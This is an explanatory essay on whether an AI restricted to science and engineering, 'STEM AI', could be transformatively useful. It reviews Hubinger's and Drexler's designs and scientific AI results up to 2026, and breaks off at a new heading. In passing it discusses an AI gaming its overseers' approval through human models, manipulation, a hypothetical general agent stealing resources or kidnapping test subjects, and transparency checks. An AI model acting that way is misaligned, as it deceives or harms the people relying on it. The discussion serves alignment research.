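# Could an AI limited to science and engineering be transformatively useful?

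## What is a science-and-engineering-only AI, and what is it supposed to achieve?

A science-only AI is a hypothetical AI that its developers would train on science, engineering and mathematics, while withholding anything that teaches it how people think. It might outperform every human expert in those subjects but would have little to offer outside them. For example, it could design a protein that blocks a virus, but it could not write a letter that persuades a health ministry to buy the drug. Evan Hubinger (2020) gave the idea its usual name, "STEM AI" (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

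Unlike a science-and-engineering-only AI, a general AI can work across most domains, including those that require understanding people, such as teaching or negotiation. Large language models tend to be general because they learn from huge collections of human writing and pick up a great deal about the writers. Interest in the narrower design comes from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Some of them doubt that anyone will solve that problem before general AI arrives. If they are right, a powerful system limited to fields such as chemistry and mathematics might deliver much of the benefit early and at lower risk, though how much is disputed.

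Limiting an AI to science and engineering is meant to keep it from learning human models, meaning anything that lets it predict what people want, believe, approve of or do. Suppose a system designs the mass transit network for a new city, and the planners who check the design like it. If the system has no model of the planners, the most likely explanation is that the design is good. If it does have one, it may have found a design that planners like whether or not it is good, so their approval is no longer an independent check. Another worry is that modelling people is very close to manipulating them. Someone inspecting a system's internals might one day be able to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about humans, but would find it much harder to tell innocent reasoning about humans from manipulative reasoning.

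### Hubinger's proposal

Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared eleven ways to use machine learning to build advanced AI. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to data instead of following rules that developers write by hand. In one of the eleven approaches, STEM AI, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. During training, they use transparency tools (techniques for working out what the numbers inside a model represent) to make sure that the model reasons only about subjects within its "sandbox", the set of subjects they have allowed it.

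The proposal relies on the choice of training data and on inspection to keep the model from considering anything outside its sandbox, but neither guarantees this. Hubinger points out that a model that considers only things in its sandbox could still create other models that might consider things outside it. He sees two possible fixes. Developers could try to rule out any internal optimisation, meaning any process inside the model that searches for whatever scores best against some goal. Or they could allow it so long as it is "myopic", meaning that it picks each output by a fixed standard, without regard to what the output will cause. He hopes that the absence of human models would make either condition easier to enforce. He does not say what developers should do when an inspection finds something forbidden, though for a related proposal, "microscope AI", he would have them halt.

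STEM AI differs from microscope AI, in which developers train a model only to predict and then study its internals to see what it has learned about the data. People make all the decisions in microscope AI, so the system doesn't act as an agent. STEM AI instead leaves out the system's model of humans, and the system may still act with some independence when solving problems in its field.

Hubinger judges every proposal by the same four tests. The two safety tests are whether people would welcome the result if a model pursued the training objective perfectly, and whether training really produces a model that pursues it. The other two concern competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether building a system this way is inexpensive enough that a team ahead of its rivals could do it without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, despite its restrictions,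 can do the jobs for which people wanted advanced AI. He includes these two tests because a proposal can be safe without being useful. Doing nothing, for example, causes no catastrophe of its own, but it doesn't change where the world is heading.

He thinks whether STEM AI performs well enough depends on what people want from advanced AI. He calls performance perhaps one of the proposal's biggest sticking points, because keeping a system to scientific problems could "massively limit the applicability" of the result. But he also thinks that solving some purely scientific problems, such as protein folding and the development of nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, as well as cures for major illnesses. For anyone who wants advanced AI for those benefits, STEM AI "might be a perfectly acceptable substitute".

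Hubinger gives no estimates to support this modest claim. A general AI of equal strength could also work on protein folding, so restricting a system to science cannot make it more useful for science. The claim must be that scientific work accounts for so much of the value of advanced AI that giving up the rest would not be a great loss. For a restricted system to be the better choice, it would have to arrive sooner than a general one of the same strength, or be safe to use when the general one is not.

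### Earlier and neighbouring designs

The idea of limiting what a powerful AI system knows is older than the name. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, developed a detailed version of it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) starts from a situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, commercial pressure guarantees that people will use them, and there is no full solution to the problem of controlling them.

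Drexler's plan begins by having such a system write the smallest program that can learn as well as the original does. (The "MDL" of the title stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be written down.) Vocabulary and historical facts take up a lot of room, and teachers can supply them later, so the smallest learner will not contain them. Drexler compares it to an infant, who can learn any language but does not yet know a word. Developers then make copies and teach each one a single specialty from a curriculum they have audited, a practice he calls knowledge metering. They can also reset a specialist to a fixed starting state before every task, so that it does not gradually build up a picture of the outside world from its work. His examples of possible specialists are superhuman theorem provers, computer architects, and systems that jointly solve the structural,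 mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems of a hypersonic aircraft.

Narrow specialists are of limited use alone, so Drexler proposes linking them together, and in an appendix he shows how this would work for engineering. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" discusses requirements with the user. A translator turns the conversation into a formal and essentially physical description of the task, and flags whatever is ambiguous or impossible. Components that never interact with the user then do the engineering. Design generators propose candidates, evaluators test them in simulation, and a curator catalogues the good ones for later use.

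In that arrangement, "science-only" can describe the part of the system that does the design work, but not the complete product. The product's outer layer includes a component that understands people at least well enough to talk about aircraft with them, though it takes no part in the design work. Drexler acknowledges the weak point of this approach, which is that safe components can add up to an unsafe whole.

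Four years later, Drexler had moved further from the strict version. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of many superhuman services, each built for a task, including strong predictive models of human approval. He argues that engineering design involves finding out what people want. He takes the same line on biomedical research. A single general agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. His alternative splits the work into many tasks, such as modelling biological systems and running experiments, and gives patients, physicians and regulators better tools while leaving them in their present roles. The 2015 specialists closely resemble Hubinger's system, but the 2019 services get some of their usefulness from exactly the knowledge that Hubinger would exclude, so a reader who cites Drexler in favour of science-only AI should specify which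 proposal they mean.

Two recent proposals sound similar but restrict something other than subject matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probabilities of statements about the world and have no goals of its own. This restricts its agency, the capacity to pursue ends by acting, but nothing in the basic design excludes human behaviour as a topic. *AI and World Models* (2026) adds an "Engineer AI" whose only function is to design devices, including computer programs, each with a theory of how the device works and a safety proof that ordinary software can check. Even this system would need a "common ground" with its user, because someone has to settle the requirements. This common ground corresponds to Drexler's outer layer, which is some evidence that an engineering system needs such a layer.

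STEM AI is different from "STEM-level AGI". *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* uses the latter term for a general system with the mental machinery to reason about the hard sciences as well as people do. The essay predicts that such systems will be good at other things too, so STEM-level AGI is a kind of general AI.

### Where the restriction falls

Restricting human modelling is a matter of degree, because almost any task that people set reveals something about them. A transit network is designed for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reflects the taste of whoever composed it. We can rate a system's human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a system that has learned nothing about people and 10 is one that predicts them as well as anything could.

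A system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task and less on how it is trained. If trainers score only results, such as whether a simulated bridge stands, the system can learn fairly little about the trainers themselves. If they also score the steps of its reasoning, it learns what people regard as good reasoning. One researcher who defends the use of human feedback guessed that scoring the steps might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add perhaps one per cent to that in a marketing system. He admitted that he made up the factor of ten, but the pattern is plausible because a physics system starts with so little human information that any addition is large by comparison.

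Here is where four familiar kinds of system might sit. Nobody has an instrument for measuring this, and the positions are rough judgements.

| System | What it has to learn | What it picks up about people | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding network | How a chain of amino acids settles into a three-dimensional shape | Which proteins biologists chose to study | 0 to 1 |
| Theorem prover | Which steps lead to a valid proof | Almost nothing if it learns by trial and error in a formal language; the habits of mathematicians if it learns from their papers | 0 to 3 |
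| Drug designer | How a molecule acts on cells and organs | Much about bodies; something about preferences if it has to decide which side effects are worth tolerating | 2 to 4 |
| Coding assistant | How to turn a request in ordinary language into a working program | What users mean, what they leave unsaid and what they will accept | 6 to 8 |

The coding assistant belongs near the top of the scale, even though programming is a technical subject, because most of the assistant's value lies in guessing what a person had in mind. A program that searches for a faster version of existing code that produces identical outputs would sit near 0. Both do engineering work, so a system's discipline does not determine which side of the boundary it is on.

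Medicine raises a similar difficulty. The table of academic disciplines in Drexler's 2015 report puts biology among the natural sciences, medicine among the professions and psychology among the social sciences, and the distinction that matters here is between physiology and psychology. Information about how the liver breaks down paracetamol would not help a system predict a choice or win an argument, so it does not count as a human model, even though it is about human beings. The distinction is much less clear for the brain. A designer of painkillers or antidepressants has to deal with what patients feel, and treatments for addiction are about what people do. The extreme case is whole-brain emulation, which means running a person's mind on a computer by scanning and simulating the brain. Designing the scanner is mostly physics, but running the emulation would amount to having the most complete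 human model possible.

Some critics go further and deny that the scale has a zero. They say practical concepts already divide up the world to suit human purposes. For example, a system told to avoid side effects has to treat some changes as important, such as a broken vase, and ignore others, such as the new position of every air molecule. That sorting reflects what people care about. On this view, no knowledge is free of human purposes except perhaps quantum field theory, the basic physics of particles and forces.

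The defenders reply that their goal is to avoid particular hazards, not to achieve independence from humans, and that a definition that counts only particle physics as safe is a bad one. They suggest more concrete targets. One is a system that never raises the question of what kind of agent built it. Another is a system that raises the question but never reaches a conclusion about humans in particular, such as that its designer has a small working memory. A third is a system that spends all its effort on one field, such as biochemistry. Developers could choose among these according to what seems feasible and what they fear most.

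The defenders have the stronger argument about definitions. The concept of temperature may partly reflect human interests, but it doesn't help a system deceive a government minister. The critics' second point still holds, however. Developers who push hard to reduce human modelling may reduce the total but drive what remains into implicit forms that inspectors don't recognise. The defenders agreed that the central difficulty is the trade-off between usefulness and caution, and that they had no formal way to tell a system to reason only about biochemistry. The restriction is therefore a matter of degree, and it can be no more reliable than the transparency tools used to check it.

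### What "transformatively useful" can mean

People who disagree about the value of a science-only AI often have different achievements in mind. They discuss at least four, and evidence that the AI could manage an easy one is only weak evidence that it could manage a hard one.

The easiest goal is a large economic or medical gain. The system achieves it if it produces results, such as a vaccine, a better battery or a cheaper way to make fertiliser, and people use them at a scale that changes lives. The first obstacle is the specification problem, the difficulty of stating a task so that a literal solution is also a wanted one. The second is the adoption gap, the delay and loss between a working technical result and changed outcomes in the world. The goal doesn't require one party to benefit more than another, or the benefits to come by a particular date.

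A decisive strategic advantage is a technical lead so great that whoever holds it could prevail over every rival. Hubinger suggests that the gains from a science-only AI might grow into one, and that the holder could then invest heavily in aligning other, more capable kinds of AI. To provide such a lead, an advance has to be hard to copy and has to help its holder compete against rivals. A cure for malaria that its discoverers publish for everyone would be a great success by the easier standard, but it would give nobody a decisive lead.

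A science-only AI might also help with alignment itself. For an ordinary advanced system, this could be easier than providing a decisive lead. For a science-only AI it is arguably harder, because alignment concerns what people intend, and the developers have deliberately kept that subject from the AI. Hubinger thinks the design does poorly here. In 2015, Drexler left open whether specialised superhuman systems could help give AI the right values. Some of the relevant work is plain mathematics, so the answer may differ between parts of the field.

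The most ambitious goal for a science-only AI is to end the acute risk period, the time in which someone could build a general AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act is an action, made possible by advanced AI, that would end this period. Some supporters of research on science-only AI think it has a small but real chance of being enough for a pivotal act, and that even a small chance is worth pursuing. The goal is hard to meet because the effect has to last and has to reach every developer in the world, including those who never adopt the restricted design. Meeting easier goals might even be counterproductive, as Hubinger warns that the technology a science-only AI produces could make general AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned.

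## What have systems confined to science and mathematics achieved so far?

Nobody has built the kind of science-only AI that Hubinger proposes, and the closest real systems are much narrower. Each learned from one kind of scientific data, such as protein structures or weather records, and does one kind of job. Their results show what restricted training can achieve within a field, but not whether a single restricted system could work across many. In 2026, general language models also began to produce serious results in mathematics and claims in biology, so the specialised systems can be compared with them.

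### Proteins

What a protein does depends largely on the shape into which its chain of amino acids folds. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but determining the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order. John Jumper and colleagues (2021) described its best-known version, AlphaFold 2, in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

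The program first searches databases for similar chains in other species and lines them up. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The network keeps one table for the aligned chains and another with an entry for every pair of positions, and passes information between them through 48 blocks. It also compares positions in threes, since the distances between any three points must form a possible triangle. A final stage turns the tables into coordinates for the atoms, and the program runs the result back through the network a few times to refine it. The program also gives its prediction for each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

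DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 experimentally determined structures. DeepMind also trained it on the network's own confident predictions for several hundred thousand other protein chains. None of this data was human prose, so AlphaFold 2 belongs at the bottom of the human-modelling scale.

AlphaFold's main test was CASP, a protein-structure prediction contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give entrants proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. They score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how much of the protein is close to its correct position, and regard about 90 as comparable with an experimental result. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. It scored 87 in the hardest category, up from its predecessor's score of under 60 two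 years earlier. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

AlphaFold 2 mostly predicts one fixed shape for a protein, although many proteins move or have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, said its in-house successor to AlphaFold 3 was more than twice as accurate on a difficult set of protein–drug pairs. The company kept the method secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

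Protein design is the reverse problem of finding a chain that would produce a wanted shape or function. Baker's laboratory trained RFdiffusion on the same public structures. It starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step until a plausible protein backbone is left. In 2023 the laboratory reported that about a fifth of the designs it tested attached to their targets. Earlier methods often needed thousands of attempts per success. Antibodies were harder to design, but in 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that it had tested at most 20 designs against each of 52 targets and found at least one working antibody for half of them. The company was reporting on its own product, but other laboratories can easily measure attachment. Laboratories now routinely design proteins that attach to chosen targets, but designing an enzyme as good as a natural one is still much harder.

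### Weather, genomes and crystals

Weather forecasting suits machine learning even better than proteins do, because every forecast can be checked within days. Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) presented DeepMind's GraphCast in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*. The model learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the step until it reaches ten days. A ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre put its own machine-learning model into daily service in 2025, which is stronger confirmation than any benchmark. These models still depend on physics-based forecasting, which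 produced the reconstructed weather they trained on and supplies the starting point for each forecast.

Genome models have a great deal of data but no such quick score. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter of DNA from about 9.3 trillion letters taken from all the main branches of life. Without training on medical data, it can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, because harmful mutations tend to make a sequence look unlike those that have survived evolution. Its developers reported that it separated harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, well. It can also write new stretches of DNA, but only laboratory work can show whether they function. For safety, the developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, which is a small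 working example of what Drexler called knowledge metering.

The most disputed results come from materials science. DeepMind's GNoME searches for crystals that should be stable, meaning they would not break down into a mixture of compounds with lower energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Amil Merchant and colleagues describe training networks on known crystals and their computed energies. The networks picked promising candidates, a physics simulation calculated the energy of each, and the team added the results to the training data for the next round. They reported 2.2 million new structures and judged about 381,000 of them to be the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

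The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The simulation may well have calculated their energies correctly, but chemists want more from a material than a low energy.

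The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. One of its models proposed recipes and was trained on published descriptions of earlier syntheses, so the system did rely on human writing, though only technical writing. Robots mixed and heated the powders, other models analyzed X-ray measurements of the product, and the software adjusted the recipe if the first attempt failed. In 2023 the team reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

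In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the X-ray evidence and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but elements often share positions at random, and many of the supposedly new products looked like known compounds with that kind of disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a human expert could analyse the samples better. The critics have the stronger case on novelty, since the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was the part that failed. The robots did make powders to order, which is useful.

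### Formal proof

Mathematics has a checker that is far harder to fool. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the software, the kernel, uses basic axioms to check that a proof has no gaps. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A system that learns to write Lean proofs can therefore get an exact mark for every attempt without a person reading any of them.

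DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from those marks. Its proving network has about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by current standards. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Thomas Hubert and colleagues, 2025), the network first trained on computer code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A separate language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Each time Lean accepted a proof, AlphaProof became more likely to make the choices that had led to it. For very hard problems, it also generated easier or related versions and practised on those first.

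Human language therefore enters AlphaProof in two places, the early training text and the translated problems. The system is still heavily restricted, because that text was mathematical and technical and the final training rewarded only valid proofs.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion program solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Only five human contestants solved one of the problems that AlphaProof did. People had translated the problems into the formal language Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had nine hours in total. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each scored 35 points, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

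Some companies still specialise in mathematics. Harmonic released its prover Aristotle in October 2025 and Axiom launched the same month, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Axiom trains its own models for mathematics. Mehta reported in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and neighbouring subjects, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The work verified known mathematics and did not require new theorems. It also involved some human judgement, since one of Axiom's Lean experts taught the agents what good code looks like.

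General models have also produced formal proofs. Early in 2026, one with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. Experts had not expected this to be possible yet, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*.

### Mathematics from general models

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 contains research-level problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

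Unsolved problems are a stronger test than problems with known answers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen.

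OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Copies of the model worked as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. When about 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

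OpenAI's proof applies to a fluid pushed by a smooth, carefully chosen outside force. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, but Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a controversial loophole. Many mathematicians care more about whether a flow can break down without an outside force, which the proof leaves open.

Outside checks have since supported the result, but a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code does not correspond to the 166-page paper that accompanied it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written argument. Readers have also struggled to learn anything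 from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that its ideas might help the field after "some serious re-writing".

The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on similar problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and had used OpenAI's tools. He suggested that OpenAI's model might have benefited from his work. OpenAI at first said this was unlikely but that it could not rule out an effect from anonymised usage data. By 10 September it had investigated and said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the result, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*.

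In October OpenAI released 722 more mathematics papers by AI. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language. The company has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. According to the post, Lean code from an AI needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and as of mid-November nobody had done them systematically for this collection. The number of correct new theorems in the 722 papers is therefore still unknown. Later in October, OpenAI claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium problem, but withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of physicists considered them.

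The best-confirmed result came from Anthropic. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code exactly matched the one in Mathlib, ruling out a proof of something subtly different. Finally, several independent programs checked the proof itself.

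Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's general model. By his account, he chose the approach and directed the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Claude then went well beyond him and supplied key steps, some of which he says he does not yet fully understand. The result is therefore strong evidence of what a mathematician can do with a general model, but weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have solved Navier–Stokes without an outside force, but nobody outside their team had checked the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

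### The enzyme dispute

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and a claim from September 2026 shows how much that matters. Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its biologists had told about 950 agents to search DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, the agents found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* described this as weeks or months of work for an expert. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats next to the gene for one of these enzymes and the gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

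Human scientists ran all the laboratory experiments. They do not yet know what the discovered system does, and no journal has reviewed the work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary and noted that they do not demonstrate gene editing.

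Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their work, but they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Anthropic regards the repeating array and its associated protein as Claude's main contribution, but Mestre says his group had found both more than a year earlier. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on what his group typed into Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

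Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its training data, so whether Claude's finding was independent of that work will probably remain unresolved. If Mestre is right about the overlap, his work would support the pattern being real but make it less likely that Claude found it first.

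### Comparing the results

| Result | System | Degree of restriction | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Very high: protein chains and structures | Strong: blind contest, then wide use |
| Ten-day weather forecasts, 2023 | GraphCast | Very high: weather records | Strong: comparison with real weather; forecasters have adopted similar models |
| Effects of mutations, 2025 | Evo 2 | Very high: DNA, without some viruses | Partial: agrees with known variants; new DNA needs laboratory tests |
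| 381,000 stable crystals, 2023 | GNoME | Very high: crystals and computed energies | Partial: other laboratories made 736; chemists dispute novelty and usefulness |
| 41 new compounds, 2023 | A-Lab | High: crystal data and published recipes | Poor: critics found no new materials |
| Olympiad silver-medal score, 2024 | AlphaProof and a geometry program | High: mathematics and code, with a language model as translator | Strong: Lean and contest marking |
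| FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6%, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None | Good: known answers |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | None | Good for the Lean theorem; the written paper does not match it |
| 722 mathematics papers, 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | None | Incomplete: about 45% have Lean code; three retractions |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Alpöge with an internal version of Claude | None | Strong: Lean and Mathlib communities certified it |
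| Enzyme system, 2026 | Claude agents | None | Weak: function unknown, priority in dispute |

Restricted systems have done best where they had plenty of data and an automatic way to score success, but the score seems to matter more than the data. AlphaProof had few human proofs to learn from, so it was trained largely on its own attempts, which the Lean software checked automatically. Evo 2 had trillions of letters of DNA, yet its new sequences still need slow laboratory tests. The score also has to measure what people want. GNoME's simulation measured stability when chemists wanted new and useful materials, and the A-Lab's software accepted X-ray patterns that human experts rejected. Both are cases of the specification problem, and more data of the same kind would not have prevented either.

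General models follow much the same pattern. Their firmest results are in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and their claim in biology is the least certain. This suggests that whether a field has a good automatic score is a better guide to where AI will succeed than whether the AI is restricted. General models have clearly overtaken restricted ones in mathematics, but specialised systems are still the standard tools for protein structure and weather, and a general model that needs a protein structure can run AlphaFold.

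General models produced most of the newest work, but much of it was less open-ended than it sounds. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are among the most precisely stated questions in science, so only the route to an answer was open. The enzyme search was more open-ended, since the agents had to decide what counted as interesting. So was the work that led to a result about the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic announced in August 2026. Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns this function, but found the result along the way, and two of the company's mathematicians then examined it. These are better examples of exploration, though there are fewer of them and people did much of the work of judging their value.

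None of this shows that a system has to understand people to do such work. A valid proof about fluids contains nothing about anyone's beliefs or desires, and Lean would accept it from any source. General models have a practical advantage, because human writing contains many examples of how to break a problem into parts. A system that had to discover those methods by trial and error would need far more computing power. But mathematics papers and textbooks provide much of the same help, and a science-only AI could read them, though it would learn something about how mathematicians think. AlphaProof used roughly this approach.

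Money explains a large part of the difference. AlphaProof's network was small, while OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words or code) on Navier–Stokes alone, using a model that had already had far more training. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the system of cooperating agents contributed less than 10% of the success, and gave most of the credit to the underlying model. OpenAI used a general model because that is the kind it builds, and nobody has published a comparison with a model of the same size trained only on mathematics, code and scientific papers. Axiom comes closest, but its work on the Stacks Project shows the value of specialising in mathematics, which a model can do even if its training data includes general human writing.

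General training probably makes advanced mathematics easier to reach by some unknown amount, and companies probably had other reasons to pay for it. A restricted system with the same resources might do as well in mathematics as a general one. There is less reason to expect this in the rest of science, because each success by a restricted system so far has been in a single field, and nobody has shown that one such system can carry a method from one field to another.

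## Can a system that does not understand people choose the problems that matter?

People chose nearly all the problems that scientific AI has solved so far. AlphaFold's developers decided that protein shapes were worth predicting, and OpenAI's staff told their agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations. If a science-only AI needed people to choose every problem for it, it would be more like a very good tool than a scientist.

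Someone has to pick a goal, such as cheaper electricity, work out which smaller problems would help reach it, and decide when an answer is good enough to use. Picking the goal requires knowing what people want, but finding the smaller problems often doesn't. Whether judging an answer requires it depends on the problem, since a proof is either valid or not, but someone has to weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects.

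### From a solar panel to a crystal

Suppose someone asks for a cheaper solar cell. The cost of solar electricity is roughly a panel's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it produces. A square metre of panel in a sunny place might receive 1,700 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year. At 20% efficiency, it would produce 8,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity over 25 years. If it cost $170 to make and install, each kilowatt-hour would cost 2 cents. At 30% efficiency and the same panel cost, each would cost about 1.3 cents. Glass, frames and labour cost much the same per square metre at any efficiency, so simple arithmetic is enough to identify efficiency as a promising sub-problem.

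Physics then narrows the request for a cheaper solar cell to a question about the energies of two crystal structures. Silicon wastes much of the energy in blue and green light because each particle of light frees only one electron and the surplus becomes heat. A second layer on top can capture more of that energy if its band gap, the minimum energy needed to free an electron, is about 1.7 electronvolts, compared with silicon's 1.1. Caesium lead iodide has a suitable band gap in its black crystal form, but at room temperature it tends to turn into a yellow form that absorbs too little light.

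| Question | Where it comes from | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| How can solar electricity cost less? | The original request | The wish for cheap electricity |
| How can a panel produce more electricity per dollar? | The definition of cost | Which costs count, and how to weigh money now against money later |
| How can the same area produce more? | Arithmetic | Nothing |
| Which material would work well on top of silicon? | Physics of light | Nothing |
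| Which of those materials are affordable and acceptable? | Prices and chemistry | Whether lead is tolerable on a roof |
| Which change in composition would keep the crystal black? | Energies of the two forms | The temperatures at which panels will have to work |

Four of the six steps depend on human purposes, but in each case someone can write those purposes down as a number or a short rule, so the system never has to predict what anyone will think.

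However, the derivation can miss solutions that aren't technical. In the United States, more than half the price of a home solar system goes to non-hardware costs such as permits, sales and installation. The quickest way to make solar power cheaper might be to simplify the permits, which an AI limited to physics and chemistry would never suggest. It would find a good technical sub-problem without determining whether a technical sub-problem was the best place to start.

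### Stating the task

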